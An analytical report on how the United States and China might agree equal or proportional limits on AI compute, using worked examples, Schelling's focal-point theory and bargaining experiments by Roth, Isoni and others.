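# Equal or Proportional Limits on AI: Focal Points, Fairness and the Fallback of Racing

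## What an equal or a proportional limit would mean

Developers need specialised chips to train AI models and run them for users. The capacity of those chips to perform calculations is called compute. A government could therefore restrain AI by limiting compute, and two rival governments could agree on how much each may have.

Even if the United States and China both preferred some limit to an unrestrained race, they could fail to agree on the numbers, because each would gain from a higher limit for itself and a lower one for the other. The simplest formulas are an equal limit, which sets the same ceiling for both, and a proportional limit, which ties each side's allowance to a measure such as the compute it already has. Because the two countries start with very different amounts of compute, these formulas would produce very different limits, and a government that would gladly sign one might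 reject the other. A cap here means a limit on a country's total stock of compute, not on a single data centre or training run.

### How much compute each country has

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, calculate a country's total compute as its stock of AI processors, weighted by each processor's effectiveness. In April 2026 they estimated that the United States had roughly 10 times as much compute as China, and likely between 9 and 12 times as much. On those figures, China holds between 8% and 10% of the two countries' combined compute. Chip stocks grow quickly, so by December a ratio from April is only a rough guide.

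Yearly production suggests that the gap could widen. In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared the expected output of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, with that of Huawei, its main Chinese counterpart. One version used deliberately generous figures for Huawei: 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures compare the yearly output of two companies, not the total stock of chips in two countries. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and China's stock includes imported chips. Still, if China could get only what Huawei makes, its share of the combined stock would probably shrink.

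Imports could narrow the gap. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s (a powerful Nvidia chip, one generation behind the newest) as American customers buy. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. By April, Phillips-Robins and Tan noted, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million. But in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Bessent is right, most of these exports have not happened.

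All of these figures are uncertain. To estimate China's stock, an analyst has to guess at the chips already installed, the capacity of Chinese factories, legal imports, smuggling and how long chips last. Even estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The Trump administration thought it could make 200,000, while Phillips-Robins and Tan cite a figure of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. McGuire attributes a much lower estimate to the same firm, of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. By that estimate, Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that go into the chips) but had too little memory to turn them all into finished chips.

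Negotiators would also have to decide which country's limit each chip counts towards. Chinese firms have been able to rent American chips through the cloud, and some of the data centres they rent from are outside both countries. Each country's total would therefore depend on whether the limit counted chips by location, owner or user.

### The formulas on one example

To compare the formulas, suppose the *leader*, the side with more compute and stronger AI when the bargaining starts, has 90 units of compute and the *follower* has 10. This 9 to 1 ratio is at the low end of the April estimate. The units are arbitrary, and the example leaves out every other country.

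Under a *freeze*, each side stays at its present level, so the limits are 90 and 10. Under an *equal percentage cut*, each side gives up the same fraction of what it has. A 20% cut leaves 72 and 8, which keeps the ratio at 9 to 1. The leader gives up 18 units, nearly twice the follower's original stock, while the follower gives up 2.

A *fixed ratio* sets unequal limits in a stated proportion, which can differ from the present one. A ratio of 5 to 3 could mean 75 units for the leader and 45 for the follower, or 50 and 30, so the ratio alone doesn't determine the limits. An *equal ceiling* is one limit that applies to both sides, whatever each has now.

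| Formula | Leader's limit | Follower's limit | Effect on the leader (now at 90) | Effect on the follower (now at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 90 | 10 | No change | No change |
| 20% cut for each | 72 | 8 | Cuts 20% | Cuts 20% |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3, with the leader at 75 | 75 | 45 | Cuts 17% | May grow 4.5-fold |
| Equal ceiling of 50 | 50 | 50 | Cuts 44% | May grow fivefold |
| Equal ceiling of 200 | 200 | 200 | May grow 2.2-fold | May grow twentyfold |

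The last two rows both set equal limits, but they are very different agreements. At 50, the leader has to switch off or give up almost half of its chips while the follower builds. At 200, neither side gives up anything. An equal ceiling above 90 makes neither side cut, and one between 10 and 90 makes only the leader cut. Below 10, both must cut, but by very different proportions. A ceiling of 8 would reduce the leader's stock by 91% and the follower's by 20%. A proposal for "equal limits" that doesn't specify the ceiling therefore leaves open most of what the leader would want to know.

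A high ceiling also takes time to have an effect. If both stocks grew by 50% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the leader would reach 200 units after about two years, when the follower would have between 22 and 23. The agreement would restrain nobody until then. After that, the leader would have to stay at 200 units while the follower kept growing for more than five years to draw level. Although the limits would be equal from the day of signing, the two sides would not have equal compute until about seven years later, if ever. A follower that cannot make or buy enough chips gains little from being allowed to own them.

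An equal ceiling has broadly the same effect even if the starting ratio is somewhat different. If the ratio is 12 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the leader has about 92 of 100 units and the follower about 8. A ceiling of 50 units each then cuts the leader's total by 46% instead of 44%, and lets the follower grow to six and a half times its starting size instead of five.

Measurement is a bigger problem for a freeze or an equal percentage cut than for an equal ceiling, because the first two use present holdings as their baseline. Suppose the follower has 8 units and persuades the leader that it has 10. A freeze at declared levels would let it add 2 units, a quarter of its stock, but the false declaration would gain it nothing under an equal ceiling of 50. Inspectors would have to count chips under any of these limits to check compliance. But the parties could set an equal ceiling, or a fixed ratio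 with stated limits, without first agreeing on how many chips China has, which even American analysts currently disagree about.

### The bargaining range

A side's *fallback* is what it gets without an agreement, which here is racing. The *bargaining range* is the set of agreements that both sides prefer to their fallbacks. If a deal falls outside this range, at least one side will refuse it, however fair it looks, because that side would do better by racing.

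Suppose the total is fixed at 100 units and the two sides bargain only over the split. The leader would rather race than accept a limit below 60, and the follower would rather race than accept one below 15. These minimums are invented, and the real ones would depend on what each side expected from a race. With these minimums, the leader's limit can be anywhere from 60 to 85, and the follower gets the rest. In whole units, that makes 26 agreements that both sides prefer to racing.

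The follower would reject a freeze, since it would get 10 and wants at least 15. The leader would reject an equal split, since it would get 50 and wants at least 60. So neither of the two most obvious formulas works with these numbers, although both sides would accept many other splits. Either formula could succeed with other numbers. For example, an equal split would be acceptable to both sides if the leader were willing to take 45.

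If the total is *T*, the leader's minimum is *a* and the follower's minimum is *b*, then the leader's limit must lie between *a* and *T* − *b*. An acceptable split therefore exists only if *a* + *b* is no greater than *T*. If the leader insists on 90 units and the follower insists on 15, they need 105 in total, so no split of 100 will satisfy both. Raising the total might help, but it might not, because each side also cares about how much the other is allowed. A leader that accepts 90 when the follower gets 10 may not accept 90 when the follower gets 30.

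When the range contains many deals, both sides gain from any of them, so mutual gain is not a reason to choose one over another. The leader can correctly tell the follower that 85 to 15 is better for the follower than racing, and the follower can correctly reply that 60 to 40 is better for the leader than racing.

Each side has a motive to hold out, and neither knows the other's minimum. Suppose the leader offers 65 to 35. The follower believes the leader would go down to 50, so it refuses and waits for a better offer. But the leader's minimum is 60, so it decides that the follower is not serious and goes back to building data centres. Although neither behaved stupidly, both are now worse off than they would have been at 65 to 35.

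The two sides need something besides mutual gain to choose among possible deals. They might use a prominent number, which the economist Thomas Schelling thought could bring two parties' expectations together. They might also look to the strength of each side's fallback, a fairness principle that both accept, or a precedent from an earlier treaty. These can point to different deals, and none of them helps if the deal it points to wouldn't benefit both sides.

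### Where US–China talks stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about amounts of compute. They held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). President Trump was publicly discouraging about where the talks might lead. He said AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

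On 25 September the White House nevertheless announced a standing dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American and Chinese announcements side by side. They match almost word for word, except that the Chinese one keeps the term "AI". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A binding cap on national compute would presumably face the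 same objection.

Chinese expectations for the next round were practical and modest. The commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), said the two sides could make progress by working out common grades of AI risk, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and placing AI within a wider framework of exchange that gives more countries a voice. Common risk grades are a basic step, because governments that have not yet agreed on what counts as a serious risk are some way from agreeing on how many chips would create one.

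In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

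None of the announced topics is a numerical limit on compute, equal or otherwise. Ratios of compute already figure in American policy, but as something for the United States to enforce alone. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, wants Washington to approve chip exports only while the ratio of American to Chinese data-centre compute is at least 10 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan would aim for perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. The United States could act on either figure without China's agreement. A negotiated limit would need that agreement, and China might never sign up to a ratio that the United States can impose through its export licences.

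## Why equal numbers stand out in bargaining

Both sides gain from any deal in the bargaining range, so mutual gain doesn't determine which one they sign. Negotiators still settle on particular numbers, and the best-known account of how they do so is Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling began with people who want the same thing but cannot talk, then gave them opposed interests, and finally let them talk.

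### Agreeing without talking

Suppose a husband and wife lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. He cannot simply work out where she will go, because she will go where she expects him to look, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on. They have a good chance of meeting only if some place is obvious to both, and each is confident that the other finds it obvious too. Such a place is a *focal point*, an outcome that stands out to both sides, so that each expects the other to expect it.

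Schelling tried puzzles like this on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When people had to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet someone in New York City with no place or time arranged, most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. (His respondents were in New Haven, which he thought might explain the station.) Two-fifths of those who had to write the same positive number as a partner wrote 1. When 41 people had to divide $100 into two piles the same way as a partner, 36 made the piles equal.

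To work as a focal point, an outcome often has to be unique as well as prominent. In another test, people had to find each other using a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one.

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later ran such tests with paid participants, in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). Asked for the first year or English city that came to mind, many people gave their year of birth or home town, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). When people could earn money by matching a stranger's answer, most wrote 1990, the year of the experiment, and London. So people can distinguish what is obvious to them from what will be obvious to someone else.

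### Dividing without talking

Schelling then gave his respondents puzzles in which their interests partly conflicted. In one, two people had to divide $100 without communicating. Each wrote down a claim, and if the claims came to no more than $100, each got what he had claimed. Otherwise, neither got anything. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50, and two of the others claimed $49 and $49.99. A split of $70 and $30 would have worked just as well if both people had expected it, but nothing in the puzzle gave them a reason to.

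A small change to the problem moved most people away from an equal split. In the next version, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 in tax between them. Each wrote down how much he would pay. If the two amounts covered the bill, each paid what he had written. If they fell short, each had to pay the full $25. Schelling pointed out that this is the same problem as dividing the $100, but with a smaller sum, because each person owes $25 and they can share a $25 refund if they agree on how to split it. Of the 10 people with the lower income, 7 wrote $10, and of the 6 with the higher income, 5 wrote $15, which divides the tax in proportion to income rather than equally at $12.50 each. A progressive tax might have been fairer, but no particular progressive rate was obvious enough for two people to choose it independently.

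When Schelling added details of family size and spending habits to the question, most people at both income levels went back to an equal split. They divided in proportion to a relevant figure when there was only one, but split equally when there were several. Unfortunately, he gives no counts for the version with added details, which is closely relevant to compute.

An outside suggestion could also override equality. In a puzzle about $16 that one person had lost and another had found, a mediator separately proposed to each that the owner take $11 and the finder $5. All 15 respondents wrote claims that matched this proposal.

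### Where a concession can stop

Schelling thought governments need focal points even though they can talk to each other, because talking does not settle how far each side is prepared to go. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explained that at least one party would accept something worse than the deal on the table if the alternative were no deal, and that the other party knows it. "There is no resting place," he wrote. A party makes the final concession because it thinks the other side won't, and what the other side will do depends on what it expects of the first.

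His solution in the later book was a conspicuous number, which provides the missing resting place. Someone who has been demanding 60% and comes down to 50% can plausibly stop there. If he comes down to 49%, the other side will assume he will keep sliding, since any reason for stopping at 49% would work equally well for 48%. In the same way, an army that retreats to a river can expect the enemy to believe it will make a stand there, but not if it retreats half a mile past the river. The reason for stopping can be weak, as long as the side that stops can ask "If not here, where?" and the other side has no good answer.

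The leader and follower in the earlier example are dividing 100 units of compute. If the leader lowers its share from 80 to 73, the follower has good reason to ask it to accept 72 next. If the leader moves to 50, it can say that it has accepted equality and will go no further, and the follower would need a new argument to ask for 55 for itself. The equal split can therefore stop the bargaining from either direction.

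That helps only if the equal split is inside the bargaining range, and in the example it was not. The two sides would need to agree on a split that gave the leader between 60 and 85 units, and several simple ratios fall in that range, including 3 to 2, 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 4 to 1. The negotiators are then in the same position as the people on the map who went to a crossroads. The leader can insist on 3 to 1 and the follower on 3 to 2, and both can defend their choice as a simple ratio.

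### Conspicuous shares that are not equal

In Schelling's account, equal shares are not the only salient outcome (one that stands out). He observed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something crudely simple, such as equal shares, shares in proportion to a common magnitude like national product or population, or the shares agreed in an earlier negotiation, even a logically unrelated one. Middle Eastern oil-royalty agreements converged on 50-50 within a few years of the Second World War. But when governments set their contributions to the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, they agreed on 1% of gross national product. A flat percentage is as crude and round as an equal share, but it requires very unequal payments.

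The United States had wanted the 1% formula from the start. Schelling thought this strengthened the example about as much as it weakened it. A side that gains from one conspicuous formula will try to make it the obvious one, and much of the skill in bargaining may lie in what a side does before formal talks begin. Schelling noted that a committee dividing costs is already constrained by whether its terms of reference call them "dues" or "taxes", and by whether its staff have prepared national income or balance-of-payments figures. A side that would lose from the obvious answer can also obscure that answer with extra definitions and data, as he had done with the tax puzzle.

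An equal ceiling on compute would be one of several options that stand out. The parties could also set limits in proportion to national income or population, borrow a ratio from an old treaty, or keep their current levels of compute. The status quo was a focal point in Schelling's tests too, and existing holdings are an obvious basis for a proportional limit.

### What gives 1 to 1 an edge

There is only one equal ratio but many proportional ones, depending on which measure the parties choose. Limits in proportion to population would allow China about four times as much compute as the United States, while limits in proportion to existing compute would allow the United States about ten times as much as China. Each government can find a measure that suits it, and the other can find an objection, so proportionality alone does not give them a number.

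Two governments also need no data to choose equal limits, so they can agree on them first and argue about how to count chips only when they have to check compliance. If they argue about counting before they choose a ratio, they may end up in the same position as people given the cluttered tax puzzle, in which so many facts were relevant that no single one could settle the answer.

Any departure from equality is also easy to see. Once two sides have accepted 1 to 1, a proposal for 52 to 48 is plainly a request for an advantage. If they have accepted 8.7 to 1, a proposal for 8.9 to 1 can pass as a corrected estimate, and so can the next proposal. Round proportional ratios have some of the same protection. The 10 to 1 ratio that John Moolenaar wants American export policy to preserve is easier to defend against small revisions than 8.7 to 1 would be, though not obviously easier than 9 to 1.

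But equality fixes only the ratio, and the parties must also choose how high to set the ceiling. Schelling's favourite example of a limit that held without formal agreement was the absence of poison gas from the battlefields of the Second World War. He argued that "no gas" was simple, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Nobody proposes banning compute entirely, and any ceiling above zero is a matter of degree, so negotiators would need a second focal point for the level.

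### What happens when the conspicuous option favours one side

Schelling's samples were small. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested his idea more rigorously in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Each player chose X or Y, and both earned money only if they chose the same letter. The instructions (reproduced in a web appendix) told both players that it was in their interest to match. When a match paid each player $5, 76% chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time.

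The researchers then made X slightly better for one player and Y slightly better for the other. With payoffs of $5 and $5.10, only 52% chose X, and the expected rate of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% that players would have achieved by tossing coins. With payoffs of $5 and $6 the rate was 46%, and with $5 and $10 it was 47%. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), explains that players failed to match in two ways. When the difference was ten cents, they tended to pick the option that favoured the other person. When it was a dollar or more, most picked the option that favoured themselves.

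In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the payoffs from a tenth of the original amounts to three times as much. Higher stakes made players more likely to match when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal.

Choosing X or Y is not much like bargaining, so this evidence alone is a weak reason to think focal points are nearly useless when interests conflict, as they always do in bargaining. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) set up something closer to bargaining in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*. They adapted a task from the 1994 experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which players had matched by assigning circles on a grid to the nearer of two squares. In the new version, two players each had a base on a grid, with discs worth money scattered between them. Each player claimed discs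 without communicating, and if both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. A disc's position did not affect its value or who could claim it. Still, when one disc was worth £6 and the other £5, 76% of the players on the left and 78% of those on the right claimed the disc nearer to their own base, even though this gave one of them less.

The table gives the players' expected earnings as a percentage of the money available. It compares games that had one disc near each base with games in which each disc was equally far from both bases.

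| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Discs equally far from both |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Conflict of interest weakened the focal point here too, but gradually. With a difference of £1, the players still did much better than they did without the cue, and nearly all of the benefit disappeared only when the division was 10 to 1. The results probably differ from those of the X and Y games because the cue is of a different kind. A disc near a player's base looks as if it belongs to that player, but the letter X has no connection with either player and so doesn't indicate who should have more. *Novel evidence of team reasoning* makes this point about ownership, and adds that claiming discs directs players' attention to their own takings, whereas the X and Y games put the two unequal payoffs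 side by side.

 

*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) also reports a new test with 100 participants. This time a player lost only the discs that both had claimed, so claiming everything could never reduce a player's own earnings. Yet in 20 of the 24 games, at least half of the players left at least one disc for the other person. Players were again more likely to claim the discs nearer to them.

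Conflict over who gets more hinders coordination more than unequal payoffs do in themselves. In *The Pizza Night Game*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) designed a game in which the same player earned more wherever the two coordinated, so they had no reason to disagree about which outcome to choose. Even when one player stood to get 17 and the other 4, they coordinated more often than players in games where each wanted a different outcome. Any two governments dividing a total would face that conflict, because each could hope to get the larger share.

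### Equal against proportional

Isoni and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden that comes closest to the choice between equal and proportional limits. Two players each held four cards. Together they held four aces, which were worth £10 as a set and nothing otherwise. Without communicating, each player claimed a share of the £10. When each had contributed two aces, 95% claimed £5. When one had contributed three aces and the other had contributed one, an equal split would give them £5 each, while a proportional split would give them £7.50 and £2.50. About half of the players still claimed £5 (48% of those with one ace and 52% of those with three). A third of the players with one ace claimed only £2.50, but just 12% of those with three aces claimed the full £7.50, while another 24% claimed £6.

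So equality was the stronger focal point, and the players who had contributed more made surprisingly modest claims. But the second focal point made some claims incompatible, because £6 or £7.50 for one player and £5 for the other adds up to more than £10. On these percentages, at least one in six random pairings would have ended that way, with both players getting nothing.

### When the players can talk

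Open bargaining gave equality a much larger advantage. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) used the same kind of grid but gave pairs of players 90 seconds to make, withdraw and accept claims while watching each other's moves on screen. The first set of sessions had 144 students and the second had 168. With two discs worth £5 each, 155 of 156 pairs split the money equally, most of them within ten seconds. In another game, the discs added up to £10 and their positions suggested a split of 7 to 3. None of the 72 pairs chose that split, and 82% divided the money equally.

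Position mattered only when the players could not divide all the money equally. With discs worth £6 and £5, 151 of 156 pairs shared out the whole £11, and in 100 of those pairs each player took the nearer disc. With discs worth £8 and £3, the effect of position was too small to distinguish from chance, and about a quarter of the pairs got nothing.

Players also tended to reject equality when it meant leaving money unclaimed. One game had three discs worth £5 each, one near each player and one in the middle. Leaving the middle disc alone would have given each player £5, and the layout made this an obvious choice. Only 11% of pairs did it, while 77% agreed on £10 for one player and £5 for the other. An equal ceiling that made the leader retire a large part of its chips might meet similar resistance. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a limit on compute is meant to leave some capacity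 unused, whereas the players had no reason to want an unclaimed disc.

The timing of the agreements went against Schelling's theory. He had argued that talks with a fixed deadline must end with a moment when each side acts without hearing the other's reply. Either side can wait for that moment, so whatever would be focal without communication should also govern the talks. But the layout of the discs mainly affected pairs who settled within the first minute. By the last 30 seconds, in most of the remaining pairs, both players were demanding the larger share and waiting for the other to give way.

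Together, the experiments suggest a rough order of influence. When people can talk, they strongly tend to choose an equal division that wastes nothing, if there is one. If there isn't, a cue that connects a person with a share modestly influences who gets more, as long as the difference is small. A purely arbitrary label has little effect once interests conflict. Existing holdings and old treaties connect particular countries with particular shares, so they resemble the nearby disc more than the letter X.

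None of this proves that people settle on equal splits *because* equality is conspicuous. They may like equality, feel guilty about taking more, or expect others to punish greed. Isoni and colleagues regard separating these motives as an unsolved problem. The cause hardly matters for predicting what two students will do, but it matters for two governments, because a government that feels no obligation to share equally with a rival might still use an equal number as a convenient place to stop.

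### From students to governments

The experimenters gave both players identical opportunities, which is probably the biggest difference from a negotiation over compute. Either student could claim any disc, and neither started with nine-tenths of them. In the experiment with aces, where one player had contributed more, the proportion claiming half fell from 95% to about 50%. Those players were dividing only £10, and their cards had been dealt at random. A government that has spent years and enormous sums building its lead will presumably feel more entitled to its advantage than they did.

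Inequality between the players does not always make them less egalitarian, though. Isoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe in which the two players had unequal opportunities. One possible agreement gave each player 45, and another gave them 46 and 75. Of 48 pairs, 22 chose the equal payoffs and 19 chose the unequal ones, although both players would have earned more from the unequal ones. A follower might likewise refuse a deal that improved its own position if the leader gained far more.

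Governments decide through groups of officials, and the little evidence on how groups use focal points is mildly encouraging. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found that teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were nearly equal. But a foreign ministry is very different from a pair of students. Officials with months to prepare can produce a dozen measures of compute, each with its own ratio, and may do so deliberately if the simplest formula puts them at a disadvantage.

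Governments also know less about each other than the students did. This might well weaken a focal point, even though a side that doesn't know exactly who gains from a formula has less reason to resent it. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) hid from each player what the discs were worth to the other. Players followed the cue less often than when they knew all the values and knew that their interests conflicted. American and Chinese negotiators would also be guessing at what another unit of compute was worth to the other side.

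We also can't assume that the same formula stands out in Washington and Beijing. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing gave American and Indian participants a choice between two unequal divisions and an equal one. The Indians were more likely to follow the researchers' prompt when it highlighted one of the unequal divisions, while the Americans responded more strongly when it highlighted the equal one. This is a reason to be careful about generalising from Western students, but the study had no Chinese participants, so it doesn't show which formula would stand out in Beijing.

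The evidence from real conflicts is suggestive but hard to interpret. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Sugden proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union may have tacitly agreed to give way in each other's spheres of influence, the Americans over Hungary in 1956 and the Soviets over Cuba in 1962. But military strength would explain both outcomes about as well, since each superpower gave way where its rival could most easily fight. Schelling's cases from diplomacy are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that he picked out negotiations that ended in round numbers and did not count the ones that did not.

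Unlike students, governments bargain while other people watch, which gives them a reason to hold on to conspicuous numbers. Schelling noted in 1956 that negotiators often make public statements that stir up opinion against any concession, so that they can tell the other side they cannot give way. A legislature can serve the same purpose by restricting what the executive may sign. Simple numbers suit this tactic because voters, legislators and allies can tell whether a negotiator who promised parity got it, while few could tell whether 8.7 to 1 was a good result.

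The same tactic can destroy a deal. If both sides publicly commit to different numbers, neither can move, even when both would prefer many possible agreements to racing. Schelling suggested that parties who fear this may keep their talks secret. Bessent has already said publicly that American laboratories need to keep their lead. If the administration repeats this often enough, it will find it harder to sign an equal ceiling on compute, even if it comes to favor one.

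## Rival meanings of equality

Negotiators who agree to treat both sides equally still have to decide what will be equal. Two governments could hold equal amounts of compute, cut their stocks by an equal percentage, or give up an equal number of units. Only the first gives the 1 to 1 ratio that strongly attracts people when they divide money, yet each side can sincerely call its own choice equal.

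### The same word, different limits

Suppose the leader has 90 units of compute and the follower has 10, and they agree to reduce the total from 100 to 90. Equal levels would leave each side with 45. Equal percentage cuts of 10% would leave them with 81 and 9. If each gave up five units, they would have 85 and 5, so the follower would lose half of its compute and the leader would have 17 times as much as the follower.

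An agreement might instead let both sides grow, but by less than they would in a race. The table also shows the limits each formula would produce if the combined total could rise to 200.

| What is equal | Leader and follower if the total falls to 90 | Leader and follower if the total rises to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 45 and 45 | 100 and 100 |
| Percentage change | 81 and 9 | 180 and 20 |
| Units removed or added | 85 and 5 | 140 and 60 |

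Equal percentage changes preserve the ratio of 9 to 1, while equal unit changes preserve the gap of 80. The leader therefore does best with equal unit cuts when stocks must shrink, and with equal percentage increases when they are allowed to grow. The follower does best with equal levels in both cases.

Both sides would have respectable arguments. The follower could say that two sovereign countries should have the same rights, and that a percentage cut makes its inferiority permanent. The leader could reply that an equal ceiling requires an enormous sacrifice from one country and none from the other.

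### Equal chances or equal money

In the late 1970s the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues began a series of experiments in which two kinds of equality conflicted. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews the first, which the two had published in 1979. Two players, each with his own prize to win, had to divide 100 lottery tickets. A player with 40 tickets had a 40% chance of winning his prize and otherwise got nothing. If the players did not agree before the deadline, both got nothing. They sat at separate computer terminals and could type almost anything to each other, but they did not know whom they were bargaining with.

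The researchers used tickets instead of cash because bargaining theories like John Nash's start from how much each side values each possible deal. This value depends partly on the side's attitude to risk, which an experimenter cannot observe directly. With tickets, a player wins either one prize or nothing, so each player wants the best possible chance of winning. The theories then predict that the players will take 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know them.

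When both prizes were $1, the players split the tickets equally on average. In another game, one prize was $1.25 and the other was $3.75. Fifty tickets each would give the players equal chances, but the player with the larger prize could expect three times as much money. If the player with the smaller prize took 75 tickets and the other took 25, each could expect about 94 cents.

The eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. In the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average. But according to Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, agreements tended to cluster around two outcomes, equal chances and equal expected money.

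By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen, which Roth and Malouf also review, all ten pairs split the money equally. They bargained face to face over 60 poker chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other, and divided them 40 to 20, so that each player got 40 cents. Roth and Malouf repeated the task anonymously, with tokens worth one cent to one player and three cents to the other. When both players knew these values, 37 of the 41 agreements that divided all the tokens fell between an equal split of the tokens and an equal split of the money, inclusive. Bargaining in person may have made it harder to defend taking more money than the other player, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

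### What happened when knowledge was uneven

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied whether each player knew the other's prize. One player always had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. Equal chances again meant 50 tickets each. Equal expected money meant 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player, an average of $4 each. Both players, only the $20 player, only the $5 player, or neither knew the other's prize. In half of the pairs, both players were also told who knew what. In the other half, each player was told only that the other might or might not know his prize.

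The 20 to 80 cluster appeared only when the $5 player knew both prizes. When the $5 player did not, agreements clustered around 50 to 50, even if the $20 player knew that this split would give him four times as much money on average as the $5 player. The table shows how often talks failed. The figures come from *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on the experiments.

| Who knew both prizes | Failures when both players knew who knew what | Failures when they did not |
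|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

In the worst case, a third of the pairs ended with nothing. The $5 player knew that the other prize was larger and asked for more tickets to make up for it. The $20 player, who did not know the prizes differed, was sceptical, and the $5 player could not tell whether this scepticism was honest or a bargaining ploy.

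Roth reports that $5 players who knew both prizes got more tickets when they reached a deal, but they more often ended without one. The two effects cancelled out, so knowing both prizes made them no better off overall.

Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, argues that the players used ideas of fairness to coordinate, not simply to be fair. When the $20 player was the only one who knew both prizes, he usually refused to reveal his own. Many of the $5 players suspected they were getting a bad deal, but most of them settled for 50 to 50 because it was the only equal split both players could identify.

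Crawford also describes Roth's explanation for the failures: each player had two reasonable demands and could not be sure which one the other would make. Suppose the $5 player demands either 80 tickets or 50, and the $20 player demands either 50 or 20. The talks fail only if they demand 80 and 50. If the $5 player is undecided, a gamble on 80 must be worth as much to him as a safe 50, so the $20 player must settle for 20 five times out of eight and hold out for 50 the other three. By the same reasoning, the $5 player holds out for 80 six times out of ten. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.375 gives a failure rate of 22.5%, which is between the 17% and 26% observed when both players knew both prizes. But a later, larger experiment showed that this model does not fully explain how failure rates vary.

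Not every measure gave the players a rival idea of equality. In a 1981 experiment, researchers stated the prizes in tokens. When players knew how many tokens the other player could win but not what the tokens were worth, they went back to dividing the lottery tickets about equally. Unlike an imbalance in money, an imbalance in tokens apparently gave nobody a convincing claim to more tickets.

Experience also affected which kind of equality players accepted. In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) set one player's prize at $40 and the other's at $10. Each player played 25 games, and in some groups the first 15 were secretly against a computer. The computer's play led one group to expect equal chances and another to expect equal money. When the players then faced each other and could see their opponents' recent results, those with different expectations obtained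 different payoffs. Because the prizes were the same in every group, this suggests that an earlier settlement can influence which meaning of equality prevails later.

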